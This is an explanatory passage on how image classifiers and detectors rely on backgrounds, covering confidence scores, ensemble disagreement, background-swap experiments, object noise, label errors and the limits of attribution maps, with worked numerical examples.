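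The choice of confidence score also affects which pictures look uncertain. If one picture has logits of 26 and 25 and another has logits of 26 and 22, their highest logits are the same, but their margins are 1 and 4. Sahoo and colleagues found that using the highest logit instead of the margin made coverage on Waterbirds more even across groups, because the margin carries more information about whether the bird and the background agree. The change also raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points at the 80% target. On NICO++, which has 60 object categories in six contexts, it raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. A score that makes coverage more even can therefore be worse at identifying errors.

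In a network trained on Waterbirds, correct answers on mismatched pictures may also be less stable. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looked for training pictures that were unusually sensitive to small disturbances after training. Its test flagged about 70% of each mismatched group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. But matched pictures are so much more common that they still made up 63% of those flagged. The network had already trained on all these pictures with the correct labels, so the result can't show how confident its errors are on new ones.

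### Confident networks that contradict one another

A single network's confidence can't show whether another network with the same training would agree. An ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, can provide that information. Wimmer and colleagues used ensembles in the coloured-digit study described earlier, and their analysis depends on splitting entropy into two parts. The entropy of a list of probabilities is:

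H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

For two classes, entropy ranges from 0 when one class has all the probability to 1 when both are equally likely. An ensemble's total entropy is the entropy of its members' averaged probabilities. It equals the members' average entropy plus the mutual information, which is large when the members disagree. The table shows this split for an ensemble of two networks.

| Probability of "waterbird" from each member | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
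|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The first two ensembles both give an average probability of 0.50, the first because each network gives a probability near 0.50, and the second because its networks are almost certain but disagree. Someone who had only one network from the second ensemble would see a confidence of 0.98 and no sign of a problem. In the third, the networks all give similar probabilities, so adding more networks like them would not reveal an error they shared.

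Wimmer and colleagues trained their ensembles of three on 10,000 digits, grouped into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9). They added the colour cue to 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. Another version of the task used a single coloured pixel in the top left corner as the cue. The zeros in the test had no added colour. They repeated each experiment three times.

When 95% or 100% of the training images were coloured, the networks disagreed confidently about the zeros, so their average entropy was close to zero and the mutual information was close to its maximum. Colouring half of the images had a smaller effect. Without any shortcut, the results varied widely, and the networks disagreed completely on few images. The single pixel had a weaker effect than full colour, and when it appeared on every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training.

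They also measured accuracy on uncoloured digits from 1 to 9, which have a right answer. After 25 rounds of training, the ensembles' accuracy was 97% without a shortcut, 95% with colour on half of the training images, 67% with colour on 95% of them and 41% with colour on all of them. Guessing would give about 33%, so the last ensemble had learned little about the shapes of the digits. Disagreement was generally lower on these digits than on the zeros, but still high for the ensemble trained with colour on every image.

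This experiment shows that a shortcut can leave a network confident without good reason, but it doesn't directly test errors caused by a background cue, because the test images didn't contain the colour cue. A closer equivalent to a landbird on water would be a 4 coloured red, the colour of the digits 1 to 3. Wimmer and colleagues did not report that test, but all three networks would probably misclassify the 4 with high confidence, as in the third row of the table, and the ensemble would not flag the error.

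Their charts also show only the least confident 20% of predictions. If that refers to the confidence of the whole ensemble, this selection favours images on which the members disagree, so the charts can't show how common disagreement is across all the test images. When the ensemble was enlarged to five networks trained on fully coloured images, its members still tended to disagree strongly. But the task and networks were very small, and photographs contain many partly reliable cues instead of one added by an experimenter.

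Wimmer and colleagues caution that disagreement between networks doesn't always indicate a shortcut, since it may come from ambiguous or contradictory training data. Networks may also all learn the same shortcut and agree. High mutual information is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but low mutual information doesn't rule one out.

### Weak shared cues and strong consistent ones

A study of CIFAR-10 suggests when each hypothesis should hold. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) gave each test image a "confusion score". They averaged the predictions of an ensemble at each stage of training, calculated the entropy of that average, and took the mean entropy over all stages. They then inspected the errors with the highest and lowest scores.

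Misclassified pictures with low confusion scores tended to contain a cue associated with one other class. For example, the networks consistently labelled planes over the sea "ship". Misclassified pictures with high scores tended to lack clear features of the object and to contain cues shared by several classes, such as a white background, which is common in pictures of cars, ships, birds and deer. The error rate was higher among pictures with high scores, so confident errors caused by a single strong cue may be less common than uncertain ones.

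A cue produces less confidence when more classes share it. Suppose a ten-class network gets no useful evidence from the object, and the background adds 5 to the logit for "ship" and nothing to the others. Softmax then gives "ship" a probability of 0.94. If the background adds 5 to four classes instead, each gets only 0.25. Adding more than 5 would barely change this, because a cue that supports four classes equally can't raise any of them above 0.25 by itself. A strong cue can therefore lead to a low-confidence error when several classes share it equally. Waterbirds can't show this effect, because it has only two classes and a cue shared by both would favour neither.

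Şimşek and colleagues judged the cues by looking at the pictures, without measuring attribution or changing the backgrounds. Their score also combines the two parts of entropy, so a high score could mean either that every network's prediction was uncertain or that the networks made confident but different predictions. In the second case, each network might have relied strongly on a different cue, and any error it made would belong in a high-confidence bin.

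How simple a cue is probably matters too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that networks relied almost exclusively on simple misleading cues, such as the brightness of the background or the opacity of a watermark. Accuracy fell steeply on images where those cues suggested the wrong answer. It fell less with more complex cues, such as gender in portraits. The study measured accuracy, not confidence, but a network that relies almost exclusively on one cue has little competing evidence to lower its confidence.

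These results suggest that classifiers should make background-related errors with low confidence when the object is unclear and the cues are weak or support several classes, and with high confidence when one simple cue strongly favours a single wrong class and the object provides little evidence against it. A picture can also fall between these cases. In an example from *Concept Regions Matter*, CLIP recognised an African elephant. When the researchers made the animal smaller in the frame, CLIP's label changed to "freight car", probably because of a railway track. Across all the pictures with railway tracks, CLIP most favoured the labels locomotive, bullet train and freight car. It might therefore have very high confidence that such a picture shows a train but low confidence in each of the three labels.

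## Experiments that change the background or weaken the object

A researcher can test whether a network relies on the background by changing the background, keeping the object and seeing how the output changes. This is a more direct test than an attribution map, which only estimates how much each region contributed. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used both methods on the same networks in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. When they added noise to objects and backgrounds separately, the networks differed greatly in which noise hurt their performance more. But the networks' Grad-CAM maps overlapped the objects to a similar degree, so the maps alone would not have shown most of the difference.

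Changing the background can also change things the researcher meant to keep the same. Cutting out an object may leave rough edges, remove part of the object or keep a fringe of the old background, and the composite image may look unlike any photograph in the training data. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the pasting rather than the new background.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao and colleagues controlled for this problem in ImageNet-9, the nine-class dataset that Adhikari and Mopuri later used. They cut out each object with GrabCut, a program that traces outlines, and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. Both conditions have the same kinds of rough edges, but only a same-class background reliably suggests the right label. The background gap is accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus accuracy with random-class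 backgrounds.

The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures from the nine broad classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Random-class background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The ImageNet network lost 19.9 points with random backgrounds, but it lost 13.9 of those points even when the new background came from the right class. This leaves a gap of 6.0 points between same-class and random backgrounds, and the other network's gap was more than twice as large. Without the same-class condition, the two networks would seem to rely on the background about equally, because the other network's total loss was 20.7 points.

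The gap probably underestimates background use because the classes are broad. The bird class combines 52 ImageNet classes, so an ostrich with a same-class background could appear on a duck's pond. A network that associates ostriches with dry grassland would lose that cue in both conditions, so the gap would not include its effect.

Reliance on the background depends heavily on the training pictures. The gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points in five networks trained on ImageNet and from 12.6 to 22.0 points in five trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain this difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more training pictures of the same classes had no noticeable effect. Training on random-class backgrounds had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowering it on the originals.

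For 87.5% of the objects, a search over many backgrounds found at least one that made the network predict the background's class. The single most misleading insect background made a network label 52% of the other objects "insect", but few backgrounds came close to that.

They also estimate that the network needs the background to label about 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted a picture if the network labelled the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a background from a random class. This count has no same-class control, so it includes pictures on which the pasting itself caused the error.

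### How accuracy changes with the mismatch

A random background may suit the object or clash with it. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured this mismatch on a continuous scale. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and classes that the network treats as similar tend to have similar weights. They used these weights to calculate the dissimilarity between every pair of ImageNet classes, averaged over ten classifiers. They then took 260 backgrounds with the original object removed and pasted in objects from classes at every level of dissimilarity to the original class, producing 953,862 composites.

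Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models tested, by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the least similar. The average fall was 14.5 points, or 9.9 points after adjusting for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and each cut-out. The contrast at the object's edge explained almost none of the remaining fall. The result depends on the definition of distance, since distances based on the meaning of the class names gave quite different curves. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes with buildings or other human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

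Bersch and colleagues also tested the object and background separately. With the object removed, six representative models still chose its exact class for 13.3% of the backgrounds on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among a thousand classes. With the object on black, white or random noise, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original pictures. Models therefore get most of their accuracy from the object, but the natural background also helps. Part of the drop in accuracy may be due to the unnatural look of a cut-out on a plain background.

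Their analysis of ViT-B/16 bears on mistakes made under uncertainty. They converted the network's numbers for each image patch into a class prediction and found errors in which many patches predicted the right class but the network's final answer was wrong. In 98.7% of these errors, the right class was among the network's top five, typically in second place. They wrote a rule that promotes the second-placed class if its logit is close to that of the top class, the patches that support it are close together, and the two classes are not closely related. On 75,000 composites, the rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong.

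Thousands of the errors on unfamiliar backgrounds thus had a small logit margin, although the network had plenty of evidence for the object. In these cases the network may be uncertain because the evidence conflicts, which is different from relying on the background because the object is faint. The researchers chose the rule's thresholds on the same pictures, so the rule might work less well on new ones.

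As the mismatch grew, however, accuracy fell mainly because of a different kind of error, in which few patches predicted the object's class at all. An adding classifier would be unlikely to behave like this. The background seems to affect how well this transformer recognises the object itself, but such an interaction alone isn't evidence of fallback.

### Backgrounds that are hard for many classifiers

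Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether backgrounds that mislead some classifiers also mislead others. The study used eight kinds of animal and vehicle and eight kinds of background, such as sea, snow and building. Each pairing assigned every kind of object a different background, which gave 40,320 possible pairings. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing, then tested it on other classifiers with new photographs. Their average accuracy was 43.7% on this pairing, compared with 50.3% on random pairings.

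Li also pasted every object back onto its own surroundings to check whether pasting itself affected each classifier. Li excluded a classifier if its number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight. This removed two of the 20 test classifiers on the first set of photographs and six on the new set. The check can miss a problem if pasting spoils some answers and corrects an equal number of others. The exclusions hardly mattered, since the drop for all 20 classifiers was 6.5 points, measured against a slightly different baseline.

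Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused the largest drops. When the four labels involved were excluded, the remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, too little to meet Li's criterion. Compared with a plain grey background, buildings lowered the first 20 classifiers' accuracy on airplanes by 51 points and clouds lowered it by 4, while no background changed their accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. An average background effect can therefore hide large differences between classes.

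It is also hard to predict which backgrounds will mislead a classifier. In COCO, the dataset Li used, buildings appear in 37% of the airplane pictures, so they are not unusual near airplanes. The sea appears in only 2% of the truck pictures.

How a classifier combines its evidence may also matter. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to choose a label. It adds noise to the picture, has the generator predict that noise using each candidate description in turn, and picks the description with the smallest error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered backgrounds reduced the accuracy of such a classifier far more than that of OpenCLIP, which matches pictures directly with text. The prediction error covers the whole picture, so a small object probably has little influence on the total, as in the earlier example of average pooling.

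### What fallback would look like

The background swaps described so far show that classifiers use backgrounds, but to test whether they rely on backgrounds more when uncertain, an experiment must also weaken the object. Xiao and colleagues note that people may need the background when an object is blurry or distorted.

Statistics offers a simple model of how this could work. Suppose the object and the background each give an independent, noisy reading of the same quantity, with standard deviations σ_o and σ_b. The most accurate average weights each reading by its reliability, which is one divided by its variance. The background's weight is then:

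w_b = (1/σ_b²) / (1/σ_o² + 1/σ_b²)

If the background noise is 2 and the object noise is 1, the background's weight is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. If blurring raises the object noise to 4, the weight becomes 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8. The background's weight quadruples because the object has become less reliable, even though the background hasn't changed.

A reading of +1 means "waterbird" and −1 means "landbird". Replacing a +1 background with a −1 background lowers the average by 0.4 when the object is clear and by 1.6 when it is blurred. If the network's logit margin were proportional to this average, the background effect would be four times as large for the blurred object, which would be clear evidence of fallback.

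A well-calibrated classifier would not show that increase, because it should also become less certain when the object is blurred. If the two classes are equally common and the noise follows a bell curve, the correct logit margin is the weighted average multiplied by 2(1/σ_o² + 1/σ_b²). This multiplier is 2.5 for the clear object and 0.625 for the blurred one, so the swap changes the margin by 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 in the first case and 0.625 × 1.6 = 1.0 in the second. Blurring the object raises the background's share of the total weight from 20% to 80%, but the background's effect on the logit margin stays the same, as in the adding classifier described at the start. If that effect grew in logits, it would mean that the network treats the same background as stronger evidence once the object is blurred.

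Accuracy can be even more misleading here. Suppose an adding classifier's logit margin for the right label varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 2, and a helpful background adds 1 to the margin while a misleading one subtracts 1. If a clear object contributes 4 on average, accuracy is 99% with the helpful background and 93% with the misleading one, a gap of 6 points. If a blurred object contributes only 1, accuracy is 84% and 50%, a gap of 34 points. The gap grows more than fivefold even though the classifier gives the background the same weight.

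The same reasoning applies to comparisons between networks. In Li's study, the classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy had the largest drops on the hardest pairing. These classifiers may rely more on the background, or they may have smaller margins, so that the same change in logits alters more of their answers.

### Noise on the object or on the background

Moayeri and colleagues varied how clearly a network could see each region. They used about 5,000 test pictures from ten classes, with outlines of the objects, and added random noise either to the object or to the background at seven levels of strength. They then compared the accuracy with a noisy object, a_fg, with the accuracy with a noisy background, a_bg. Their measure is relative foreground sensitivity:

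RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here ā is the average of the two accuracies. A positive RFS means noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average, which allows a fair comparison between networks with different overall resistance to noise. For example, accuracies of 95% and 85% give an RFS of 0.5, and so do accuracies of 80% and 40%.

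As the noise increased, RFS rose in transformers but stayed roughly the same in ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention between regions depending on how corrupted the picture is. The noise was never on both regions at once, so a higher RFS can mean that the network has learned to ignore a noisy background. The transformers' increased relative sensitivity to the object therefore doesn't necessarily contradict fallback.

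In the reliability model, a rising RFS is compatible with fallback. The table uses the same two readings as before. Without added noise, the noise level is 1 for the object and 2 for the background. Added noise multiplies one region's level by two or four. One classifier adjusts its weights according to reliability, and the other always gives the background a weight of 0.2.

| Weights | Noise multiplied by | Accuracy, noisy object | Accuracy, noisy background | RFS |
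|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 2 | 76% | 85% | 0.23 |
| Adjusted | 4 | 71% | 84% | 0.30 |
| Fixed | 2 | 73% | 81% | 0.18 |
| Fixed | 4 | 62% | 71% | 0.14 |

RFS rises only in the classifier that adjusts its weights, and this classifier gives the background a weight of 0.8 when the object is at its noisiest. We therefore can't treat the rise in RFS as evidence against fallback. Real networks are far more complicated, so this doesn't show that transformers fall back on the background.

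Another result from the same study suggests that the ability to ignore a bad background explains at least part of the rise. On images with plain grey backgrounds, transformers did well, while SimCLR networks and ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks lost the most accuracy. But a network could be able to ignore an uninformative background without being able to rely on a good one when the object is degraded. Testing the two abilities separately would require swapping clean backgrounds behind noisy objects.

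Moayeri and colleagues also found large differences between classes. When classifying ships, networks were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the ship, and the maps suggest that they relied on water and coasts. If a study's blurred or noisy pictures contain more ships than its clear ones, background use will seem to increase with noise for that reason alone.

### Small objects and missing detections

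In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five object detectors on images in which they shrank, rotated or moved objects within their original scenes, and separately on images in which they kept the objects and replaced the scenes. They did not combine shrinking with new backgrounds, but they reported some results by object size, which come close to a test of whether detectors rely more on the background when they are uncertain.

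They counted an object as having a candidate if the detector produced any box that matched it reasonably well with a confidence of at least 0.01. Replacing backgrounds with smooth, cloudy noise reduced the proportion of objects with a candidate by 8.4% overall and by 22.0% for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Plain colours reduced it by 2.8% overall and 9.1% for small objects. The background thus had a larger effect on small objects, which provide less information.

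Fallback could explain this pattern, but so could the threshold effect in the accuracy example above, because a small object may be close to going undetected even before the image is changed. Errors in the outline also damage small objects more. Trimming one pixel from every side removes 19% of a square that is 20 pixels wide but only 2% of one that is 200 pixels wide. Zlotnikov and colleagues also describe the effect of natural backgrounds as more uniform across object sizes, which fallback would not predict.

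For the natural backgrounds, they scored how well each object fits each type of scene by how often the two appear together:

NPMI = log[P(o, s) / (P(o)P(s))] / (−log P(o, s))

P(o, s) is the proportion of pictures that show scene s and contain object o. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the object and scene appear together as often as they would by chance. A pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria and −0.18 in a Zen garden.

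In pictures with a single object, new natural backgrounds increased the number of missed objects by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. The detectors also made fewer false detections, so they were not simply replacing correct labels with wrong ones. The next table shows the change in the proportion of objects with a candidate, and the change in confidence for objects that had a candidate on both backgrounds. Each row covers a fifth of the pairings.

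| Fit between object and background | Change in objects with a candidate | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Results were best for pairings near the middle of the scale, whereas Bersch and colleagues found a steady decline in classifiers. The two studies define distance differently, so they don't necessarily conflict. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a highly typical scene creates precise expectations about lighting, scale and position, which a pasted object fails to meet. They found the same pattern, though weaker, in unedited photographs, so pasting probably isn't the whole explanation.

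Confidence barely changed for the objects that the detectors still found. This comparison leaves out the objects that disappeared, which were probably the ones most affected by the background. But the researchers also plotted the highest confidence for every object, counting missing ones as zero, and found that objects dropped from high confidence to zero, with little increase in the number at intermediate confidence. Lowering the confidence cutoff recovered some of the missed objects, but many were still missing even with a cutoff close to zero.

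If detectors generally behave like this, the objects that depend most on their background may never appear in the low-confidence bins. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared detections by confidence, they could only include boxes that the detector had kept, so they would have missed these objects.

Classifiers may respond differently from detectors, which can leave an object out. An ordinary classifier has to choose a class, so when the evidence for the right one disappears, another becomes more probable. The classifier's confidence in the wrong answer then depends largely on how many classes the new background suggests, as with the planes over the sea and the pictures with white backgrounds.

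## What confidence bins cannot show, and a design that would do better

A classifier with fixed weights can have a larger background share when it is less confident, as in the example of the two hawk moths. With different pictures, the same classifier can have a smaller one.

### The same weights at every confidence level

Take a classifier with two classes that adds object evidence o to background evidence b:

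m = o + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Here m is the logit margin in favour of the predicted class and p is the confidence. The table shows two pictures with the same background evidence.

| | Clear object | Faint object |
|---|---|---|
| Object evidence | 4 | 0.5 |
| Background evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence | 0.993 | 0.818 |
| Background share | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Fall in confidence without the background | 0.011 | 0.195 |
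| Fall in logit margin without the background | 1 | 1 |

The background's share is more than three times as large in the picture with the faint object, and removing the background lowers confidence about 17 times as much as in the other picture. Yet the background adds exactly 1 to the margin in both.

The derivative of softmax, which Lerma and Lucas (2023) give in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, determines how far the confidence falls. With two classes, a small change in the margin changes the confidence p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is about 0.007 at a confidence of 0.993 and 0.149 at 0.818.

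The background share also depends on confidence by construction. When object and background favour the same class, the share is b/m, and m equals log(p/(1 − p)). If b is always 1, the share is 0.72 at a confidence of 0.80, 0.46 at 0.90 and 0.22 at 0.99. We should therefore expect the share to fall as confidence rises even with fixed weights, and a study would need to find a departure from this curve to suggest any further effect.

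### How selecting errors changes the pattern

In both pictures above, the object and the background favour the same class. When the classifier makes an error, they may conflict, as with the landbird in front of water. If the object favours the true class by 0.5 and the background favours the wrong class by 1, the classifier chooses the wrong class with a confidence of 0.622. If the background instead favours the wrong class by 3, that confidence rises to 0.924, so the more confident error involves more background evidence.

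The overall pattern depends on the pictures. Suppose object and background evidence vary independently across pictures and follow bell curves, with object evidence averaging 2 in favour of the true class and background evidence averaging 0. The table gives their average contributions to the wrong label among errors at two confidence levels. Negative values favour the true class, and the share uses the absolute values of the averages.

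| Standard deviations | Confidence in the error | Object | Background | Background share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 0.5, background 2 | 0.62 | −1.85 | +2.35 | 0.56 |
| Object 0.5, background 2 | 0.92 | −1.74 | +4.24 | 0.71 |
| Object 2, background 0.5 | 0.62 | +0.35 | +0.15 | 0.29 |
| Object 2, background 0.5 | 0.92 | +2.24 | +0.26 | 0.11 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but its background share rises with confidence when backgrounds vary more than objects and falls when objects vary more. Waterbirds, with its deliberately mismatched backgrounds, probably resembles the upper rows. Ordinary photographs may be closer to the lower rows, but nobody has measured this.

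Selection also affects experiments that replace the background in misclassified images. The original background often happened to mislead the classifier, so almost any replacement will help. In the upper rows, a replacement that contributes nothing lowers the margin for the wrong label by 2.35 in the hesitant errors and by 4.24 in the confident ones, again with no difference in weights. Researchers can avoid this selection effect by comparing two new backgrounds, both chosen without looking at the classifier's predictions.

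### Small and partly hidden objects

A small object gives the classifier less evidence and leaves more of the picture as background. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (Kertész, 2021) shows a photograph labelled "American egret" in which the bird is too small for a person to recognise. *Corner Cases* compared five ImageNet networks, and all five did worst on objects of 56 by 56 pixels in one of the background groups. Such an object covers about 6% of a picture 224 pixels square.

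A region's size affects its share of the attribution even when researchers know exactly what a network uses. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes 100 networks, each trained to separate pictures of two similar species. The researchers assigned the labels at random, then altered the pictures in one class so that only the alteration predicted the label. An accurate network must rely almost entirely on the altered region, and a good map should give that region nearly all the attribution, however small it is. But any map gives a share of 1 to a region that fills the whole picture, so the paper compares the share with the size of the region.

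A study of confidence should likewise match objects by size, measured as visible area. When a fence hides half of a cow, an outline of the visible half assigns the fence to the background, and the classifier gets no evidence from the hidden half. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) lists occlusion among the common features of hard ImageNet pictures, along with unusual examples of familiar objects and pictures that could reasonably belong to several classes.

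### Other objects in the picture

A second object in the picture creates a different problem, because a classifier can name it correctly and still be marked wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and drew a box around each object that a person would notice at once. One picture has the official label "computer mouse" but also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and several other ImageNet objects. If a classifier answers "desk", the answer counts as an error under the official label, and the desk counts as background if only the mouse is outlined.

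Such errors are likely to have low confidence, because softmax divides the probability between the objects. If 60% of the errors in a low-confidence bin were of this kind and had an average background share of 0.9, while the rest had a share of 0.4, the bin's average would be 0.70. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that the classifier had relied on scenery.

The 60% is an extreme figure from *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which sorted the errors of 962 networks and found that missing labels for other objects explained up to 60% of a network's errors under the official labels. The paper also shows a picture officially labelled "coral reef" that a network classified as "rock beauty", a kind of fish. The picture shows two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, which have no ImageNet class. Here the official label names the setting,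 so a map centred on the fish would count as background use.

Volkov and colleagues found more than one valid label in 33.3% of the pictures, while earlier efforts found between 11.0% and 21.6%. This share depends on how hard annotators look and which objects they consider worth labelling. It also varies between datasets. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports about 16% for ImageNet and 48% for ImageNetV2, a newer test set that copies ImageNet's collection process.

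Correcting the labels also changes which pictures count as errors. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found no ImageNet object in 3.8% of the pictures. For EVA-02, one of the strongest classifiers they tested, the new labels raised accuracy by only 0.05 points. But their figures imply that roughly 1,400 or more pictures went from wrong to right and about as many from right to wrong. A study using the original labels would therefore put many correct answers in its error bins.

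Their boxes offer a partial remedy. They enlarged each object's box as far as possible without it overlapping another box, which kept 82% of the picture on average. Each crop contains one labelled object and most of its background. But they had to leave out objects whose boxes already overlapped, and this excludes the most crowded pictures.

### Which class the map explains

For every error, a map could explain at least two classes, the predicted one and the true one. For example, a classifier might label a landbird on water "waterbird". The bird might add 2.5 to the "landbird" logit and 2.0 to the "waterbird" logit, while the water adds 3.0 to "waterbird" and nothing to "landbird".

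| Output explained | Object | Background | Background share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Waterbird" logit | +2.0 | +3.0 | 0.60 |
| "Landbird" logit | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Waterbird" minus "landbird" | −0.5 | +3.0 | 0.86 |

All three shares are correct for the outputs they describe, but only the margin in the last row shows that the bird counted against the answer.

Lerma and Lucas also object that maps of a single logit can change when the probabilities do not. This happens if a network adds the same amount to all its logits and that amount varies with the picture. They therefore mostly favour maps of the probability, but grant that methods such as Grad-CAM can fail on these maps because the gradient is close to zero for very confident predictions. The logit margin avoids both problems.

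For Grad-CAM, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves how the choices are related. Let E_c be the map of the logit for class c before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The map of that class's probability is then:

E_c(probability) = p_c Σ_k p_k (E_c − E_k)

The sum runs over all the other classes. With two classes, this is the margin map multiplied by p(1 − p), so both maps have the same background share. With more classes, each of the other classes is weighted by its probability. If a low-confidence error has one close rival, its map mostly compares two classes. If an error has many weak rivals, its map compares the predicted class with a mixture of them. The two errors may therefore differ in background share because their maps make different comparisons.

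How well attribution maps work also depends on which output they explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested attribution methods on networks with a planted trigger, so the correct attribution was known. Methods in the Grad-CAM family did better when they explained probabilities, while methods such as integrated gradients did better with logits. Plain gradient methods did not do consistently better with either. Researchers should therefore test each method on margins before using it to compare bins.

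### Low confidence without any role for the background

Similarity between classes, such as breeds of dog, can lower confidence on its own. *BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained a small network to identify 20 kinds of tree in Bangladesh from photographs of bark. The network made 88 errors on 2,149 test pictures. In those errors, it gave the species it chose an average probability of 0.55 and the true species 0.20. The true species ranked second in nearly three quarters of them.

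In the errors that Ali and colleagues illustrate, the Grad-CAM maps for the predicted and true species highlighted the same patch of bark. They conclude that the network used the right part of the image but failed to tell the species apart. That is probably right, but the maps have only 7 by 7 cells, and the maps for two logits can peak in the same place even when the margin between the logits depends on another part of the image. A map of the margin itself would be a better check.

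Peychev and colleagues classified the errors that networks made on ImageNet, after accepting valid labels for other objects in the picture. They attributed up to 88% of a network's remaining errors on living things, and up to 50% of those on man-made objects, to confusion between similar classes. In the best networks, they attributed up to 15% of errors on man-made objects to spurious correlation, which they define as predicting a class that often appears alongside a labelled object but is absent from the picture.

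Sorting errors by type can't replace a measurement of background use, because an error's type is uncertain. Vasudevan and colleagues' experts put 52 of ViT-3B's errors under spurious correlation. Peychev and colleagues' program put only seven of them in that category, assigned 22 to confusion between similar things, and left 23 unexplained. Vasudevan and colleagues also used the category both for errors in which the network relied too much on context and for errors in which it missed context that should have ruled out its answer. The 13.8% of errors in this category therefore includes some that more attention to the background might have prevented.

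Surface texture also affects confidence. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) grouped ImageNet pictures by predicted class and by the texture they contained. In every network tested, confidence was highest when the picture contained the texture most common for that class. So an animal's unusual coat could lower confidence even if the background stayed the same.

Ali and colleagues' network was also underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.148. They trained it with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class at 0.9525 instead of 1, and they expect temperature scaling to remove most of the error. Temperature scaling keeps pictures in the same order of confidence when there are two classes, but it can change the order when there are more.

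Calibrating a network by changing its temperature can reverse which of two predictions is more confident. Suppose a network gives picture A probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for two classes, and gives picture B 0.50 for one class and 0.05 for each of ten others. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. This raises the network's confidence from 0.55 to 0.60 for A, but from 0.50 to 0.91 for B. A study that compares confidence bins should therefore report its results with and without calibration.

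### Whether attribution maps are worse for errors

If maps are less accurate for uncertain predictions, that alone could make the background share rise as confidence falls. Suppose an accurate map puts 20% of its score on the background, which covers 75% of the picture. If half of the map's score becomes noise spread evenly over the picture, the background share rises to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 75%, or about 48%.

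In an early study, *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations*, Valle, Pimentel and Veloso (2020) directly compared maps of 5,000 correct and 5,000 wrong predictions by VGG-16 on ImageNet. They changed each image's pixels in the direction that hurt the prediction, with larger changes where the map had higher values, until the label changed. Then they repeated this with the map inverted. A good map should need less change than its inverse to alter the label, so they scored each map by the difference between the two amounts. The table gives the median scores.

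| Method | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81 | 25 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies | 16 | 4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 41 | 11 |

The scores fall by about 70% to 75%, but this doesn't show that the maps are worse. Valle and colleagues expected a fall because an uncertain prediction takes less change to overturn, and they note that the methods' ranking didn't change. A simple model supports their explanation. If each unit of change lowers the margin by 0.10 with the map and by 0.02 with its inverse, overturning a margin of 3 takes 30 units with the map and 150 with its inverse. The score is the difference, 120. For a margin of 1, the amounts are 10 and 50, so the score is 40. It has fallen by two thirds, although the map is equally good in both cases. The ratio is 5 in both cases, so it would be a fairer measure.

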